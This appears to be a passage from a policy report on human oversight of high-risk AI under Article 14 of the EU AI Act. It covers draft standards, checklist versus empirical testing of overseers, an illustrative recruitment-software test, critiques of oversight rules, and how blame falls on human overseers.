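- what to do when real-time human intervention is technically infeasible
- overload of the people in charge
- testing for automation bias, with a separate clause on awareness of it
- ways to keep the reviewers of biometric matches independent

The draft also distinguishes between reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert and monitoring continuously. This distinction is useful because each arrangement fails in a different way, as do the operator's roles described earlier.

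A clause on reaction time need not specify a number of seconds. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3* describes the standard as not specific to any sector, and a single limit would make little sense for both a recruiter and a waterworks operator. It would be more sensible to require each provider to work out how much reaction time its own risks allow, as in the example of the taxi behind the bend.

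To save time, the European standards bodies decided that an AI standard can skip its final vote if the public enquiry goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, a flaw reported now could remain in the first version that providers follow.

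The vote on a European standard for quality management closed in June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) is draft international guidance on human oversight, and it does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

### Checking documents or testing people

Article 14's only numerical requirement is that two people confirm a biometric match. The article sets no minimum awareness score, maximum response time or share of errors that an overseer must catch, so somebody still has to judge whether people can oversee a system "effectively".

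Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of assessing whether human oversight meets the legal requirements. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer has had suitable training and been told about automation bias, and that a stop button exists. Alternatively, researchers can run an empirical test in which they watch overseers at work and record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

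Checklists take little effort and can reveal missing controls, but they cannot show whether people will use the controls well. The Uber test car in Tempe would have done fairly well on a checklist because it had working brakes, a phone ban and an inward-facing camera. Documents can be even weaker evidence of good oversight. IAPP reports that companies often point to an organisation chart as proof that they have assigned oversight properly.

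Testing people gives better evidence but takes time and expertise, and the result may not carry over to another workplace. Langer, Lazar and Baum also note that nobody has settled how often to repeat a test, for instance whether to do so after a software update or a change of staff. Some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once, so an overseer may correct one kind of unfairness and create another.

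They suggest combining the methods by running an empirical test where a checklist leaves the matter unclear. This seems sensible for minor risks, but a serious risk needs a test even when the checklist gives a clear result, because the checklist can assess the wrong thing. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant and an organisation could justify its choice afterwards. A tester should therefore set the pass marks before seeing any results.

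### A test for recruitment software

A test of the recruitment software might run as follows. The numbers are invented.

1. A panel of experts agrees on the right decision for 200 real applications without seeing the software's recommendations.
2. The tester makes the software wrong in ten cases. For example, it rejects a qualified applicant because it misreads a foreign certificate.
3. Thirty recruiters from companies that might buy the software each work through the applications, with their usual targets and time limits. None of their decisions takes effect.
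4. The tester interrupts at unpredictable moments to ask what the software has recently got wrong and which documents it cannot read.
5. In a second session, the software starts to reject everyone with a gap in their career. The tester records whether the recruiter stops it and how many wrong rejections she has approved by then.
6. A comparison group does the same work, but sees each recommendation only after making a provisional decision.

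Suppose the software makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and the recruiters catch 60% of the errors but wrongly override 4% of the correct recommendations. They correct 30 errors and leave 20, but they also wrongly change 38 of the 950 correct recommendations, so 58 decisions are wrong, compared with 50 if nobody had intervened. Counting only the errors they caught would make this oversight look useful. It may still be worthwhile if the errors they catch are more serious than the ones they add, since an unnecessary interview does less harm than an unjustified rejection.

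The second session tests the stop function together with the person using it. If all 30 recruiters stopped the software in time, the tester could claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such recruiters would. The reasoning is the same as in tests with drivers.

Discrimination is much harder to notice. If the software recommended 30% of qualified men but 20% of equally qualified women, someone would need to compare about 290 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. No recruiter could do this from memory, so a provider that wants oversight to protect fundamental rights has to supply running totals, and the tester has to check whether anyone acts on them.

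A test with thirty recruiters working two days each would take 480 hours, which is too much for a small company but feasible for a provider that sells to hundreds of companies. The provider could run the full test before the sale. Each deployer could then plant a few errors in its own workflow to check that its staff and working conditions resemble those in the test.

### Do the rules ask too much of people?

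Ben Green questioned the whole approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 policy documents from around the world. As Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) summarise his criticism in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, people often accept wrong outputs and sometimes override correct ones, and remedies such as training or confidence scores have had inconsistent effects. Rules that rely on human oversight may therefore help to legitimise flawed systems. Green wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

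EDPS lists similar false assumptions, among them that operators have the authority to decide and that they know what to do. One of its real cases is an algorithm that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the result, so they formally had the power that point (d) of Article 14 requires. But they had heavy workloads and too little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

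Better systems may not help if overseers have other priorities. EDPS describes experiments by the Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending received recommendations from either an AI designed to be fair or one that was not. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and participants tended to put their company's interests above fairness.

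Sterz and colleagues accept much of this criticism but point to studies in which people did catch a system's errors. They say an overseer needs "self-control", the ability to choose an action and carry it out, to do this, in addition to the power over the system ("causal power"), knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access") and fitting intentions mentioned at the start.

Whether an overseer meets the condition of self-control depends on the job as well as on her character. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Her employer can't fix this by telling her to concentrate. Intentions also depend partly on the organisation. A recruiter who has to find the best candidates and also check the software for unfairness may find that the two tasks conflict. If she has to write a report after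 each override, she may override less often than she should.

They also describe a promising way to share the work. The software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system acts alone. Otherwise a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, people decide more accurately under this restriction. But in 5% of cases the right answer is missing from the set, and to comply with point (d) of Article 14, the provider would have to let the overseer choose an answer outside it. That freedom might reduce accuracy.

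Green's objection is most convincing against rules that only require a person to be present. Article 14 requires more, and paragraph 2 treats oversight as an addition to other safeguards. Sterz and colleagues explain what effective oversight needs, but do not say how much of each condition is enough. They therefore do not refute Green, whose objection is about evidence. A provider could answer him for a particular system by testing it as described above, but Article 14 does not explicitly require such a test.

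A 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, discussed these conditions, and its report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, sets out a research programme to help fill the gap. Langer, Lazar and Baum name three tasks for the near future: finding a workable mix of checklists and tests, basing standards on current research, and studying what oversight rules achieve in practice.

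### Who takes the blame

Oversight rules can also harm the overseer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it. The EDPS quotes her observation that people do not do well when they "must jump into an emergency situation at the last minute".

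Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has enough causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and they allow several people to share responsibility. These conditions help to judge when blame is fair. The pilots on the fatal 737 MAX flights had cutout switches, but the first crew had never heard of MCAS and the second did not know the limits of manual trim. The Uber operator is a harder case because she could have put her phone away, but her employer had given her a job in which attention predictably fades.

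Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on providers and deployers, not on the overseer personally. An employer could still blame her after an accident, and a log that records only her click on "approve" would make this easy. A fairer log would also record what the screen displayed, how long she had to decide and how many other cases were waiting.
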